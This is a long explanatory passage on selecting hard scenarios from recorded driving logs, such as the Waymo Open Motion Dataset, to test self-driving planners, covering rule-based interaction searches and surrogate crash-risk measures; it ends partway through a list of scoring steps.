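# Testing self-driving planners on hard scenarios selected from recorded traffic

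## Recorded driving and why most of it tests a planner poorly

The planner is the part of a self-driving car's software that decides what the car does next, such as whether to brake, change lanes, turn or wait. Developers revise planners constantly and need to know whether each new version is safer than the last. Testing on the road is slow and puts other people at some risk. Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* that thorough road testing would take a prohibitive amount of driving because dangerous moments are rare. Much testing is therefore done in simulation, and much of the simulated traffic comes from recordings. Cars fitted with cameras and laser scanners have been recording city streets for years, and several companies have published some of these recordings. A tester can take a few seconds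 of a recording, replace the original driver with a new planner, and see what the planner does.

Tests built from recorded driving have the great advantage of using real traffic. But most real traffic is easy to drive in, so a test that uses recordings without selecting hard scenarios will pass planners that ought to fail.

### What a log contains

A recording of real driving is called a log. The best-known public collection is the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which the self-driving company Waymo released for research on predicting how road users move. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, by Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, describes its contents. For every car, pedestrian and cyclist that the sensors picked up, the log holds a track, which gives the road user's position, heading and velocity ten times a second, along with the length, width and height of a box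 drawn around it. When a truck blocks the view or a road user moves out of range, the track has a gap, and a flag marks the missing steps. The log also holds the state of the traffic lights and a map of lane centres, lane boundaries, road edges, stop signs, crosswalks and speed bumps. The original release left out the camera images and laser scans, which would have taken up hundreds of terabytes.

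The collection has more than 100,000 segments of 20 seconds each, over 570 hours of driving from six American cities. Waymo also cut the segments into 9.1-second pieces. A scenario is a short piece like this used as one test case. The ego vehicle is the car under test, and it normally replaces the car that carried the sensors. Everyone else in the scenario is background traffic.

Waymo computed the tracks with software after the drive, using more computing power than a car carries and the whole recording, so later frames could help locate objects in earlier ones. The tracks still contain some error. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained driving software on these logs and took their examples of human driving only from the recording car, because the tracks of the other road users were noisier.

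The planner's place in the driving software determines what such a log can test. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes driving software as usually having three parts. Perception turns camera images and laser scans into a list of nearby objects and their positions. Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. Planning uses both to choose the car's path and speed. (Some newer systems, called end-to-end, train one network that turns sensor data directly into a path.) A test that runs on recorded tracks gives the planner a nearly clean version of what perception would have produced, so it examines planning and any prediction the planner does itself. It doesn't test perception, so a car whose planner passes could still hit a pedestrian its cameras missed.

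### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

The simplest way to use a log is to stop it at some moment, ask the planner for its path over the next few seconds, and measure how far that path is from the one the human driver took. In this open-loop test, the ego vehicle never follows the planner's path, and the planner starts each new plan from the human's path. In a closed-loop test, the simulator steers the ego vehicle along the planner's path, and the planner has to continue from wherever that leaves it. *NuPlan* (2021), which introduced a widely used set of recorded driving with its own simulator, offers both kinds.

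Open-loop and closed-loop tests treat small errors differently. Suppose a planner always aims ten centimetres too far to the left for each second of driving. An open-loop test measures a ten-centimetre error every time, which looks excellent. In a closed-loop test the errors add up, and after ten seconds the car is a metre out of place and perhaps in the next lane. Open-loop tests also penalize safe choices that differ from the human driver's, such as passing a parked van a little wider or waiting where the human went.

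Li and colleagues showed how badly this can mislead. Using nuScenes, a public driving dataset in which 73.9% of the material is driving straight ahead, they trained a small network that received no images of the road, only the car's speed, acceleration and turning rate and a simple direction command. Its paths were on average 0.35 m from the human driver's, against 0.46 m for UniAD, a full end-to-end system with cameras, and the two had the same collision rate on the usual measure. The usual measures ignored whether a path ran into the kerb, and the small network's paths did so nearly twice as often as UniAD's. When Li and colleagues fed blank images to VAD, a different camera-based system, its planning scores barely changed.

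Scores in the 2023 nuPlan competition also fell between open-loop and closed-loop tests. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports that most entries did well open-loop, commonly scoring between 0.80 and 0.85, and lost about 0.15 in the closed-loop rounds. The drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the open-loop score measures closeness to the human path while the closed-loop score measures collisions and progress, among other things. The underlying reason for preferring closed-loop tests, which *CriticalScenes* (2026) still gives, doesn't depend on this drop. An open-loop score cannot reflect how a planner's actions change the scene it faces next.

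The simplest way to move the background traffic in a closed-loop test is log replay, in which every other road user repeats its recorded track whatever the ego vehicle does. Replayed cars cannot brake or give way in response to the ego vehicle, so some of them drive into it when it has left its recorded path. This happened often in the tests in *AETHER* (2026).

### Interactive, complex and safety-critical

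Testers looking for better scenarios tend to ask for "interesting" ones. Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025) observe in *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* that people use the word to describe how much road users affect one another, how dangerous the situation is, or how hard the behaviour is to predict. These three properties are worth separating when choosing test cases, because a method that finds one will often miss the others.

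A scenario is interactive if one road user's motion depends on what another does. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adopts a stricter definition from traffic research, in which at least two road users must appear to be influenced by the possibility that both will want the same piece of road at the same time. For example, on a quiet, straight street with parked cars on both sides and room for one car in the middle, one driver pulls in and the oncoming driver comes through at walking pace. Nobody is in danger, but neither driver's motion can be explained without the other's.

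A complex scenario has many road users or an awkward road layout. For example, the ego vehicle might wait at a red light where five roads meet while a tram, some thirty cars and a crowd of pedestrians cross in front of it on their own signals for nine seconds. The planner has a lot to keep track of but nothing to decide. Wang and colleagues use a nearly identical case, drivers on different arms of a junction with traffic lights, as an example of road users who do not interact, because the traffic lights determine who goes first.

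In a safety-critical scenario, a collision happens or is close to happening unless someone acts to avoid it. Such a scenario can be simple and involve no interaction between drivers. For example, late at night at an otherwise empty crossroads, a car runs a red light and nearly hits the ego vehicle, passing a metre behind its rear bumper. Neither driver notices or changes speed.

Crowding, closeness and danger are each poor guides, on their own, to which scenes will test a planner well. A search for crowded scenes returns many of traffic waiting at red lights. In Waymo's collection, 46% of scenes contain more than 32 road users, but that count doesn't show whether the ego vehicle had to deal with any of them. A search for small distances returns cars standing side by side in a queue, and Ding and colleagues warn that closeness does not imply interaction. Ghodsi and colleagues count a dangerous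 scenario as worth testing only if the car had at least one way to avoid the collision, since a crash that no planner could have prevented cannot separate a good planner from a bad one.

### Why random samples test weakly

A random sample of scenarios from an archive can be used to estimate how well a planner handles ordinary recorded driving, but it is a poor way to find out which of two planners is better, because ordinary driving includes few situations where they would perform differently. Most of the time a car stays in its lane and keeps its distance. By the measure that Ding and colleagues used, fewer than 10% of nuScenes scenarios involve significant interaction, and any planner that can follow a lane and stop behind the car in front will get through the rest.

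*NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark built on nuPlan's recordings, measures this problem. It falls between the two kinds of test: the planner commits once to a four-second path, and a simulator drives that path among the recorded traffic and scores collisions, leaving the road, progress and comfort. On unselected recordings, a rule that held the car's current speed and heading, ignoring everything outside the car, scored 79%, while the human drivers scored 91%. *NAVSIM* then removed every scene in which the rule scored above 80%, along with scenes in which the human scored below 80%, many of which had labelling errors. On the remaining scenes, the rule scored 22% and the humans 95%. The filter guaranteed some gap, so these later scores shouldn't count as independent proof that the new test is a good one. The scores on unselected recordings are more informative because they don't depend on the filter.

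With real planners, the effect can go further and reverse the planners' ranking. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) compared two planners on Waymo scenarios. One, PDM, follows rules. It assumes that everyone else will hold their speed, tries out fifteen ways of following its lane at different speeds, and takes the best. The other learned to drive by trial and error in simulation, against copies of itself. A planner scored zero on a scenario if it caused a collision, left the road or failed to reach its goal. On 1,000 random scenarios with replayed traffic, PDM scored 57 out of 100 and the learned planner 53. On 1,000 scenarios selected for interaction, PDM scored 21 and the learned planner 37.

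PDM cannot change lanes, and the formula that selected the interactive set gave double weight to scenarios whose goal required a lane change or a turn. Some of PDM's fall on that set may therefore come from goals it could not reach and have little to do with other road users. The inability to change lanes is still a weakness, and the random set mostly hid it. This rule-based planner scores 92 out of 100 on Val14, the standard selection of nuPlan scenarios. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) describes Val14 as mostly simple situations that basic lane following can often solve.

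Small random samples also contain too few collisions to compare planners reliably. Cornelisse and colleagues counted at-fault collisions, meaning those that the scoring rule blames on the ego vehicle, over 10,000 random Waymo scenarios. Their best planners had one in about 0.7% of scenarios, and a version trained without any human driving had one in 2.1%. This threefold difference is easy to see over 10,000 scenarios. Over 200, a tester would expect one or two collisions from each of the best planners and about four from the other version, a difference that luck alone could produce. On the 200 most interactive scenarios from the same pool, the best planners' rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

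They report that the ranking of the methods held on this harder set, so selecting hard scenarios doesn't always overturn a result. Collision rates alone were less consistent. A model trained to imitate human drivers had a collision rate of 1.6% on random scenarios, more than twice that of their planners. On the hard scenarios its rate was 2.7%, within the range of their planners' rates.

Cornelisse and colleagues found that in many scenarios in Waymo's collection, the recording car reaches its destination without having to yield to or coordinate with anyone, even though Ettinger and colleagues assembled the collection by searching a much larger archive for interactions. This is probably because the search looked for pairs of interacting road users, and the pair can be two others, such as a cyclist and a van on the far side of the junction. Such scenarios are useful for predicting motion,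 which is what the dataset was meant for, but they do little to test a planner that will drive the recording car.

### The job, and an example to follow through it

A stress-test set is a set of scenarios chosen because they are hard. To build one, the tester searches the logs for moments when road users had to respond to one another, and ranks them by how close they came to a crash or how much trouble they give a planner. The tester then replays the scenarios with the planner driving the ego vehicle, and may edit some to make the background traffic more dangerous than it was. Finally, the tester interprets the scores, taking into account that nobody would meet this set of scenarios on an ordinary drive.

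The running example is an invented scenario in which the ego vehicle, 4.5 m long, is about to turn left across an oncoming lane. It is 20 m from the point where its path crosses that lane and is moving at a steady 8 m/s (about 29 km/h). An oncoming car is 48 m from the same point, travelling at 12 m/s. A third car follows the ego vehicle 10 m behind, also at 8 m/s. There is no traffic light, and in the log the human driver turned ahead of the oncoming car.

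The scene is interactive because the two drivers want the same patch of road at about the same time, but with three cars at one crossing it is not very complex. How close it came to being safety-critical depends on how much time separated the two cars at the crossing point. A planner given the same start might turn first, as the human did, or slow down and let the oncoming car pass. Waiting could be good driving, but an open-loop test would count it as an error.

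## Searching driving logs for interactions with rules

Finding scenes like that left turn by watching recordings would take too long, so testers write rules that a computer can check against the tracks. These rules are built from predicates, which are statements about one or more tracks that are either true or false at a given moment, such as "the car is moving faster than 5 m/s". Waymo built its motion dataset by combining predicates, and most later searches work similarly, including those that accept requests in plain English.

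### How Waymo built the motion dataset

Ettinger and colleagues wrote their predicates by hand. One was true if road user A changed lanes at time t. Another was true if A and B crossed paths with a certain time gap and a certain difference in heading. They combined the predicates using queries in SQL, the standard language for searching databases.

In the running example, if both drivers hold their speed, the ego vehicle covers its 20 m in 2.5 s and the oncoming car covers its 48 m in 4 s, so they reach the crossing point 1.5 s apart. A query for turns like this might select every pair of vehicles A and B in which A turned left, the two passed the crossing point less than 3 s apart, and their headings differed by more than 60 degrees. (These thresholds are invented.) Raising the time limit to 8 s would also return drivers who finished turning long before the other car was near.

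Waymo searched for nine kinds of pair:

- merges
- lane changes
- unprotected turns, in which the driver has to find a gap in other traffic
- left turns at intersections
- right turns at intersections
- a pedestrian and a vehicle
- a cyclist and a vehicle
- two road users who came close to each other
- two road users with high accelerations

The archive it searched was orders of magnitude larger than the resulting dataset. An archive only a hundred times larger would hold more than 50,000 hours of driving.

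Each match became a 20-second clip, with the interaction near the 10-second mark and a label on the two road users involved. Each 9.1-second scenario cut from a clip has 91 samples: ten of history, one for the current moment and 80 of future. According to Waymo's *Motion* page, these scenarios overlap by varying amounts. A scenario that starts at the beginning of a clip ends at 9.1 seconds, so it can stop just before the interaction for which the clip was selected.

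Waymo split the data into training (70%), validation (15%) and test (15%) sets. It publishes only the first 1.1 s of each test scenario, because entrants in its prediction contests have to forecast the rest. The later traffic is therefore unavailable to replay around a planner, so planner tests have to use the training or validation set. Cornelisse and colleagues used validation scenarios, which their planners had not seen in training.

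The validation and test sets each come in two versions. The standard version lists up to eight road users per scenario whose motion a model should predict, with preference given to those who turn or change speed. The interactive version lists only the pair that the search found. In the interactive validation set, 77.5% of the pairs are two vehicles, 14.9% are a vehicle and a pedestrian, and 7.6% are a vehicle and a cyclist.

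These searches depend on the quality of the tracks. Waymo produced its tracks with offline labelling software, trained on its separate Perception Dataset, because labelling so many by hand would have cost too much. Many other datasets publish the tracks that the car's own software produced during the drive. Ettinger and colleagues warn that such tracks can contain large errors, and that one road user may be split into two tracks or two road users merged into one track.

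The dataset also mixes manual and autonomous driving without labelling which is which, according to Waymo's *About* page. Cornelisse and colleagues nevertheless treat the recording car's tracks as the work of an expert human driver. In some scenarios, the "human" path that a test uses for comparison may therefore come from an earlier version of Waymo's own planner.

### What Waymo has added since 2021

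The dataset has contained 103,354 clips since its first release in March 2021. Later versions added detail to the same scenes. Waymo's release notes list lane connections (August 2021), laser scans for the first second of each scenario and driveway entrances (both March 2023), compressed camera features without the images (March 2024), better timing of the traffic-light records (October 2024), and sample routes that the recording car could validly have taken (October 2025).

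Planner tests benefit most from the lane connections, the traffic-light fix and the routes. A planner needs the lane connections to work out where each lane leads. If the traffic-light record is slightly out of sync with the tracks, a simulator can wrongly report that a planner ran a red light when the light was still green. The routes let Waymax, Waymo's simulator, check whether the ego vehicle is making progress along its route or driving the wrong way.

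Waymo ran four contests in 2025 (Waymo, 2025). In Interaction Prediction, entrants forecast the joint motion of a labelled pair over 8 s, given 1 s of history. In Sim Agents, they simulated every road user in a scene and were scored on realism, with traffic-light violations newly included in the scoring. In Scenario Generation, they generated realistic road users to add to a scene. The fourth contest, on end-to-end driving, used a new camera dataset and scored planned paths open-loop. Waymo held no formal contests in 2026, according to its *Challenges* page, though its leaderboards still accept entries. None of the four 2025 contests tested how safely a planner drives in closed loop, so anyone who wants such a test on this data has to choose the scenarios and the scoring.

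### Labelled pairs that leave out the ego vehicle

The interactive validation set is a poor source of scenarios for testing a planner, because the labelled pair can be two road users other than the self-driving car.

If the recording car in the running example had been the third car, 10 m behind the one turning left, Waymo's search would still have found the turn and labelled the same pair, and the scenario could have ended up in the interactive set. But a planner placed in the third car would only have to slow down behind the car in front, which almost any planner can do.

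The labelled pair in an interactive scenario may not include the recording car, which is easy to overlook because the file format stores the two separately. Each scenario gives the index of the recording car's track in `sdc_track_index` and lists the tracks to predict in `tracks_to_predict`, which holds the labelled pair in the interactive sets. A tester can easily find the scenarios where the recording car's index appears in `tracks_to_predict` and keep only those.

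This check discards good scenarios too, because the ego vehicle may have had to give way to someone outside the labelled pair. It also accepts some weak ones, because a pair that Waymo labelled for closeness may have passed each other without either driver having to make a decision. Searching again, starting from the ego vehicle, avoids the first problem and can reduce the second.

### Searching again from the ego vehicle

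Cornelisse and colleagues did this with a count of how often the ego vehicle's path crosses other paths. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw the recorded path of the ego vehicle, and of every other road user, as a chain of short straight segments between successive positions.
2. Count the places where a segment of the ego vehicle's path crosses a segment of anyone else's.
3. Optionally, ignore crossings at a shallow angle, where the two paths run nearly parallel.
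4. Rank 10,000 validation scenarios by this count and keep the top 200.

The method needs no map and no list of manoeuvres, and it guarantees that the ego vehicle's path meets somebody else's. Since their best planners collided more often on these 200 scenarios than on random ones, the filter does find harder cases. (The caption to their histogram of crossing counts gives the pool as 50,000 scenarios. Anyone repeating the procedure should settle this first, since the top 200 of 50,000 would be a more extreme selection than the top 200 of 10,000.)

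The count does not account for timing, however. If a pedestrian walks over a crosswalk seven seconds after the ego vehicle has driven through it, the paths cross just as they would if the driver had braked to let the pedestrian go first. The count also favours crowded scenes. The left turn in the running example scores one for the oncoming car, while a drive past a busy crosswalk might score fifteen, even if every pedestrian was waiting at the kerb when the car went by.

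The optional angle limit also has a drawback. Without it, a car that follows the ego vehicle in the same lane can score many crossings, because their nearly identical paths weave over each other. But the limit also makes the filter drop lane changes and probably many merges, since merging paths meet at a shallow angle too. Merging is one of the situations that Cornelisse and colleagues wanted the filter to find.

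A filter that takes timing into account appears in work on teaching people to drive. In *Spatio-Temporal Retrieval-based Priors for Adaptive Computational Teaching in Driving* (2026), Gopinath, Cui and colleagues built a dataset of simulated driving lessons out of Waymo's interactive validation scenarios. They wanted scenes in which one driver yields to another. Their filter takes every ordered pair of vehicles, calls one the leader and the other the follower, and accepts the pair as a yield if all of these hold:

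- The two paths, each widened by half a metre on both sides, overlap somewhere, and both vehicles have a recorded position inside the overlap.
- The leader enters the overlap before the follower, by less than a set limit.
- The follower was at its slowest before it entered.
- Both vehicles travelled more than 5 m before reaching the overlap.
- The leader's starting position was more than 5 m from the follower's approach path, which rules out one car simply driving behind another.

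The running example fits this description, with the ego vehicle as the leader and the oncoming car as the follower. The gap is 1.5 s, and the approaches are 20 m and 48 m long. The scene passes as a yield if the oncoming driver braked a little for the turning car and then sped up again. If the oncoming car held a steady 12 m/s, noise in the track determines its slowest moment, so the scene may pass or fail by accident. A tester could fix this by requiring a minimum drop in speed.

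Gopinath and colleagues then sorted the yields by time gap. Among yields that began within the first 4 s, they called those with a gap under 3 s aggressive (882 yields) and those with a gap over 4 s conservative (964). They classed the remaining 41,277 as neutral. The aggressive yields are probably the most useful for a stress-test set, because in those scenes the second driver came through soonest after the first.

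This filter also tests every pair of vehicles, so the accepted pair may again leave out the ego vehicle. It excludes pedestrians and cyclists, although they appear in more than a fifth of the interactive pairs. For a planner test, it would make sense to keep the yield conditions, require the ego vehicle to be one of the two, and allow the other to be a pedestrian or cyclist. The 5 m minimum approach would then need lowering, since a pedestrian may step off the kerb only 2 m from the car's path.

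What a scenario tests also depends on the ego vehicle's role. If it was the follower, the scenario tests whether a planner gives way, and if it was the leader, as in the running example, the planner has to judge whether it has time to go first.

### Searching for rare events in Waymo's end-to-end dataset

Searching for pairs of vehicles whose paths cross will miss events such as a mattress lying on the motorway. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's more recent End-to-End Driving Dataset, which is meant to cover such events. The dataset has 4,021 clips of about 20 s, though Waymo's website still gives the number as 5,000. Each clip has video from eight cameras, the recording car's past motion, and an instruction to go left, right or straight on.

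Waymo sorted its logs into eleven categories:

- construction
- intersections
- pedestrians
- cyclists
- manoeuvres on roads with several lanes
- manoeuvres on single-lane roads
- other road users cutting in
- debris and animals
- special vehicles such as ambulances
- a "spotlight" group of specially selected cases
- everything else

The rules for most categories use the output of Waymo's labelling software, including tracks, maps and predictions. The intersection rules, for example, detect other road users breaking traffic laws at a traffic light. For the spotlight group, Waymo used Gemini, Google's AI model, to search the logs for unusual objects.

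Xu and colleagues measured how much this search keeps from a recent set of logs covering 6,391,012 miles. The automatic search selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept roughly 30% of those, about 2,000 miles or 0.03% of the total.

The 0.03% is the share of driving that this search found and the reviewers accepted. It isn't the share of all driving that is hard, because it leaves out any event that matched none of the rules, and Xu and colleagues don't estimate how many of those there were. They also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate how rare the scenes in several datasets were, and theirs scored well above the others. That is weak evidence that their scenes are rarer, because a version of Gemini had already helped to choose some of them.

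Only about a third of the automatic matches passed review, which is reasonable for a loose search when people check every match. A tester who can't do that review would need stricter rules and would miss more of the unusual events.

Waymo released no tracks of other road users with this dataset, so a tester can't replay the traffic around a planner. Instead, human raters picked the earliest moment when the critical event was visible in the video and scored three possible five-second paths on a scale from 0 to 10. A planner earns points for staying near a highly rated path. The test is still open-loop, but it can reward more than one sensible response.

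*WaymoQA* (2025), by Yu, Lee and colleagues, selects from this dataset a second time to write questions about dangerous scenes for AI models to answer. The team started from the 47 types of pre-crash situation defined by the US road safety agency, NHTSA, and people made the final choice. They report that the critical part of a scenario often lasts only two to four seconds out of about 22. A tester who scores whole scenarios will therefore probably be scoring mostly routine driving, even in hand-picked clips.

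### Scenario types, tags and plain-language searches

The nuPlan dataset labels the types of situation in its recordings. *Towards learning-based planning* describes how the developers computed many simple attributes in a single pass over the data, such as a vehicle's speed or whether it was in two lanes at once. They combined these in SQL queries, much as Waymo did. Each match marks one moment, and the scenario includes the ten seconds before and after it. The developers checked 100 examples of each type by hand and refined or dropped any type for which fewer than about 90 were correct. (The paper gives this as a false positive rate below 90%, which must be a slip.) This left 73 types, and the 2023 competition graded planners on 14 of them.

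If 90 of the 100 sampled examples of a type are correct, the true accuracy for that type could be between about 83% and 95%, which is good enough for most purposes. The check doesn't measure how many left turns or pedestrian crossings the queries missed, which the developers say they cared less about. The labels are therefore more useful for finding examples of each type than for estimating how often each type occurs, which they do poorly.

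In *Scenario Extraction from a Large Real-World Dataset* (2023), Guo, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues applied a similar idea to Waymo's motion data using tags, which are predicates that hold over a stretch of time. Some tags describe whether a road user is accelerating, braking, cruising, standing still or reversing, and whether it is turning left, turning right or going straight. Others describe its relation to the map, such as approaching a crosswalk.

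Two road users count as interacting if their outlines touch after each is doubled in length and width, or if their outlines would overlap within five seconds if both kept their current speed and rate of turn. A scenario type is a combination of tags. For example, a vehicle passing a cyclist requires both to be going straight and close together, with the cyclist to one side. Once the tags exist, defining a new scenario type doesn't require processing the tracks again.

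Ettinger and colleagues report that the first Argoverse, another public dataset, took more samples from lane changes, turns and intersections. Outside researchers have since added descriptions in ordinary language to its successor, Argoverse 2. In *RefAV*, Davidson, Ramanan and Peri (2025) wrote 10,000 queries about situations that matter for planning, covering 1,000 of the dataset's 15-second recordings, or only a little over four hours in total. A search method has to determine whether the situation occurs in a recording, when it starts and ends, and which road users are involved.

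Davidson and colleagues found that existing models that take video and text together did poorly at finding the scenes directly. In their own method, a language model turns the query into a short program that calls functions from a fixed library, each of which tests something simple about the tracks. For a car that brakes for a cyclist, the program might call one function to find braking cars, another to find cyclists in front of them, and a third to keep the overlap. The program resembles one of Waymo's queries, except that a language model chose and combined the predicates. A tester can read the program to see why it selected a scene.

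Later work has tried to fix the method's weaknesses. *SMc2f* (2026) proposes searching in stages from coarse to fine, because the method becomes slow when a query involves many relations between road users. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (2026) adds functions that analyze the camera images, because a fixed library of tests on tracks can't cover every query. The system also runs each program on real recordings and uses a summary of the results to repair the program. Deng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge*, had a coding agent write the programs. They kept those that scored above 0.8 on the training recordings, then showed them to the agent as examples for new queries.

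That score is the average of a program's accuracy when the situation was happening and its accuracy when it wasn't. Otherwise, a program that always answered "no" would score well on rare situations.

Plain-language searches are quicker to write, but the vagueness of ordinary words adds a new source of error. The entry by AutoMine's developers notes that "passing" and "overtaking" may imply different conditions. A tester who asks for cars that "cut in" should read the generated program to see what distance and speed it uses.

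### How rule-based searches fail

The simplest failure is that nobody wrote a rule for the event. Waymo's nine kinds of pair include no animals or debris, and its end-to-end dataset needed a category for everything else. Other gaps are harder to notice because a rule seems to cover the event. Suppose the driver in the running example had waited for the oncoming car, then for two more behind it, and the scenario had ended before the turn. The ego vehicle's path would cross nobody's, so the crossing count would be zero and the yield filter would reject the scene. Testers would want to keep it, because a planner that pulled out too soon would fail there.

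A tester can look for interactions that the rules miss by reading a random sample of the scenarios that the filter rejected. People rarely do this because most of the sample will be dull. Guo and colleagues instead tested their tags on traffic from CARLA, a driving simulator, where they knew which scenarios they had created. This shows whether the logic of the rules is right, but it is less informative about how they work on real tracks, which have errors that simulated ones lack.

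The AutoMine paper lists common track errors, including missing detections, noisy headings, single road users broken into several tracks, and identity switches, in which one track jumps to a different road user. An identity switch can turn two cars driving side by side into two paths that cross. Even a 10 cm error in one position makes the computed speed wrong by 1 m/s for that tenth of a second, and the acceleration wrong by 10 m/s², which is harder than emergency braking. A search for high accelerations will return that moment unless the tester smooths the track first.

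Ranking makes this worse. Errors may affect only a small share of scenarios, but they produce extreme values, so the affected scenarios collect at the top of the list, from which the tester selects. *NAVSIM*'s filter, described earlier, removed many such scenes.

Repairing the tracks can introduce errors. Guo and colleagues fill each gap with a straight line between the last position before it and the first one after it. This works for a car that passes behind a van for half a second, but if the car turned a corner while it was hidden, the line cuts the corner and may pass through a parked car or the ego vehicle's lane. Gopinath and colleagues left the gaps unfilled, so their filter may miss some yields but won't detect false ones caused by badly filled gaps.

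Thresholds cause subtler errors. Some earlier searches detected a turn by checking that a car's heading changed faster than a set rate for a set time, and Guo and colleagues note that this misses quick turns and slow ones. Their own rule starts when the rate of turn exceeds a low threshold, ends when it falls below it, and tags a turn if the heading changed by more than 45 degrees in between. This handles most turns, but it can miss one that is interrupted. If a driver begins a 90-degree left turn, stops halfway for an oncoming car, and then completes it, the stop splits the turn into two 45-degree parts, and neither is tagged. The rule therefore tends to miss the kind of turn that involves an interaction.

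A single threshold can also correspond to different speeds for different road users. Guo and colleagues treat a road user as stationary if it moves less than 1% of its own length between samples. The limit is therefore 0.45 m/s for a 4.5 m car and 1.2 m/s for a 12 m bus, so a bus moving at nearly walking pace counts as stationary.

The remaining problem is that even a search with the right rules can return the same scene many times. Waymo's scenarios are overlapping windows cut from longer clips, and a busy junction that ranks highly in one window will often rank highly in the next. Cornelisse and colleagues put the training set at 500,000 scenarios, and these come from about 72,000 clips, so each clip yields about seven scenarios on average. Separate clips may also come from the same drive, such as several from one slow trip past a stadium as the crowd leaves.

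A set of 200 scenarios might therefore contain only 120 distinct situations. A planner that handles one of them badly can fail four or five times, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The crossing-count procedure has no step to remove these repeats. A tester can keep only the highest-ranked window from each clip, but must first find the repeats. Waymo moves the origin of the coordinates from scene to scene, so comparing positions directly is unreliable. The tester may have to match the shape of the road map or the relative positions of the cars instead.

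Repeated scenes do more damage when they appear in both the training and test sets, because a planner can then do well on a scene it was trained on. Yu and colleagues kept everything taken from one scenario in the same set. Someone selecting from Waymo's motion data would have to keep all scenarios from one clip together, since two nine-second scenarios can overlap for most of their length.

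## Ranking recorded scenarios by how close they came to a crash

Rule-based searches return far more scenarios than a tester can use. Gopinath and colleagues' filter accepted about 43,000 yields, of which only 882 were aggressive. To choose among the matches, testers can rank them by how close they came to a crash. Recordings contain almost no crashes, so testers use surrogate safety measures, which are numbers computed from tracks as a proxy for crash risk. Accident researchers introduced the first of these measures in the 1970s.

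### Measures for following and for crossing

*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) reviews 43 of these measures. Five are enough to understand most rankings of recorded traffic.

| Measure | Formula | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | d / (v − u) | following |
| Time headway | d / v | following |
| Deceleration needed to avoid a crash | (v − u)² / 2d | following |
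| Post-encroachment time | t₂ − t₁ | crossing |
| Difference in time to conflict point | s₁/v₁ − s₂/v₂, ignoring the sign | crossing, merging |

In the first three rows, d is the gap between the two cars, v is the speed of the car behind and u is the speed of the car in front. In the fourth row, t₁ is the time when the first road user's rear leaves the spot where the paths cross, and t₂ is the time when the second one's front reaches it. In the last row, s₁ and s₂ are the road users' remaining distances to that spot, and v₁ and v₂ are their current speeds.

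Suppose a car travelling at 13 m/s is 10 m behind one travelling at 10 m/s. Its time to collision is 10 / 3 = 3.3 s, which is how long the cars would take to touch if both held their speed and direction. To avoid a collision, the car behind must slow by 3 m/s before the gap closes, which takes a steady deceleration of 3² / (2 × 10) = 0.45 m/s², or very gentle braking. The formula assumes the driver brakes at once. If the driver took a second to react, the gap would shrink to 7 m and the required deceleration would rise to 0.64 m/s².

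Time to collision and the deceleration needed to avoid a crash can rank the same scenes differently. A car 10 m behind another and 3 m/s faster has a time to collision of 3.3 s and needs to brake at 0.45 m/s². A car 20 m behind and 6 m/s faster has the same time to collision but needs twice the braking, 0.9 m/s². Both times are well above 1.5 s, the threshold below which a model developed by the US Federal Highway Administration counts a conflict, according to *A microsimulation approach for the impact assessment* (2020).

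Time headway is the time the car behind would take to reach the point where the car in front is now, which is 10 / 13 = 0.77 s in this example. It doesn't depend on the leader's speed, so it is finite even when the gap is steady. The third car follows the ego vehicle at the same speed, so its time to collision is infinite and it needs no braking. Its headway is 10 / 8 = 1.25 s, which is roughly how long its driver would have to react if the ego vehicle braked hard. Several countries use headway to set recommended following distances and fines.

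These three measures work poorly for the left turn itself. If both drivers hold their speed, the ego vehicle is out of the way before the oncoming car arrives, so time to collision is infinite throughout. Post-encroachment time measures how close the two cars came. The ego vehicle's rear clears the crossing point after (20 + 4.5) / 8 = 3.06 s and the oncoming car arrives at 4.0 s, so the gap is 0.94 s. The difference in time to conflict point at the start is larger, at the 1.5 s worked out earlier, because it compares the two front bumpers and ignores the ego vehicle's length.

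Both figures are calculated with the crossing as a single point. If the cars are 2 m wide and cross at right angles, the ego vehicle has to travel another metre to get clear, and the other car reaches its path a metre sooner, which reduces the gap to 0.73 s. Testers who draw the crossing area differently can therefore report different values for the same scene, so a threshold is only meaningful if the tester also states how they drew it.

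Post-encroachment time is defined only when both road users pass through the same spot. *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) therefore reports it only for people who crossed in front of the test vehicle, and uses time to collision for those who stopped first. The difference in time to conflict point avoids part of this problem because it can be calculated at every moment before either road user reaches that point.

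Glasmacher, Krajewski and Eckstein (2022), in *An Automated Analysis Framework for Trajectory Datasets*, adapted it for recorded traffic. They check every point that the two driven paths share, up to 5 s ahead, and keep the smallest difference. In towns they drop paths that meet at less than 20 degrees, because headway already covers cars in the same lane.

Westhofen and colleagues also assessed which measures suit an unprotected left turn. They rejected time headway because it was designed for following another vehicle, and time to collision because simple motion models often predict no contact in such a turn. They found post-encroachment time suitable. They based many of these judgements on their own expertise, because they found no published evidence for many measures.

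### Combining the measures into one score

A Waymo scenario may hold fifty road users, over a thousand pairs and 91 time steps, and a ranking needs a single number for all of it. Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023), in *SafeShift*, compute one in five steps:

1. Convert each measure so that a larger value means more danger, for example by using 1 divided by the time to collision.
2. Take the largest value that each measure reached during the scenario.
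3. Multiply these values by fixed weights and add them up. This gives every road user an individual score, from measures such as speed and acceleration, and gives every pair a joint score, from measures such as headway and time to collision.
4. Add each road user's individual score to the scores of all the pairs it belongs to.
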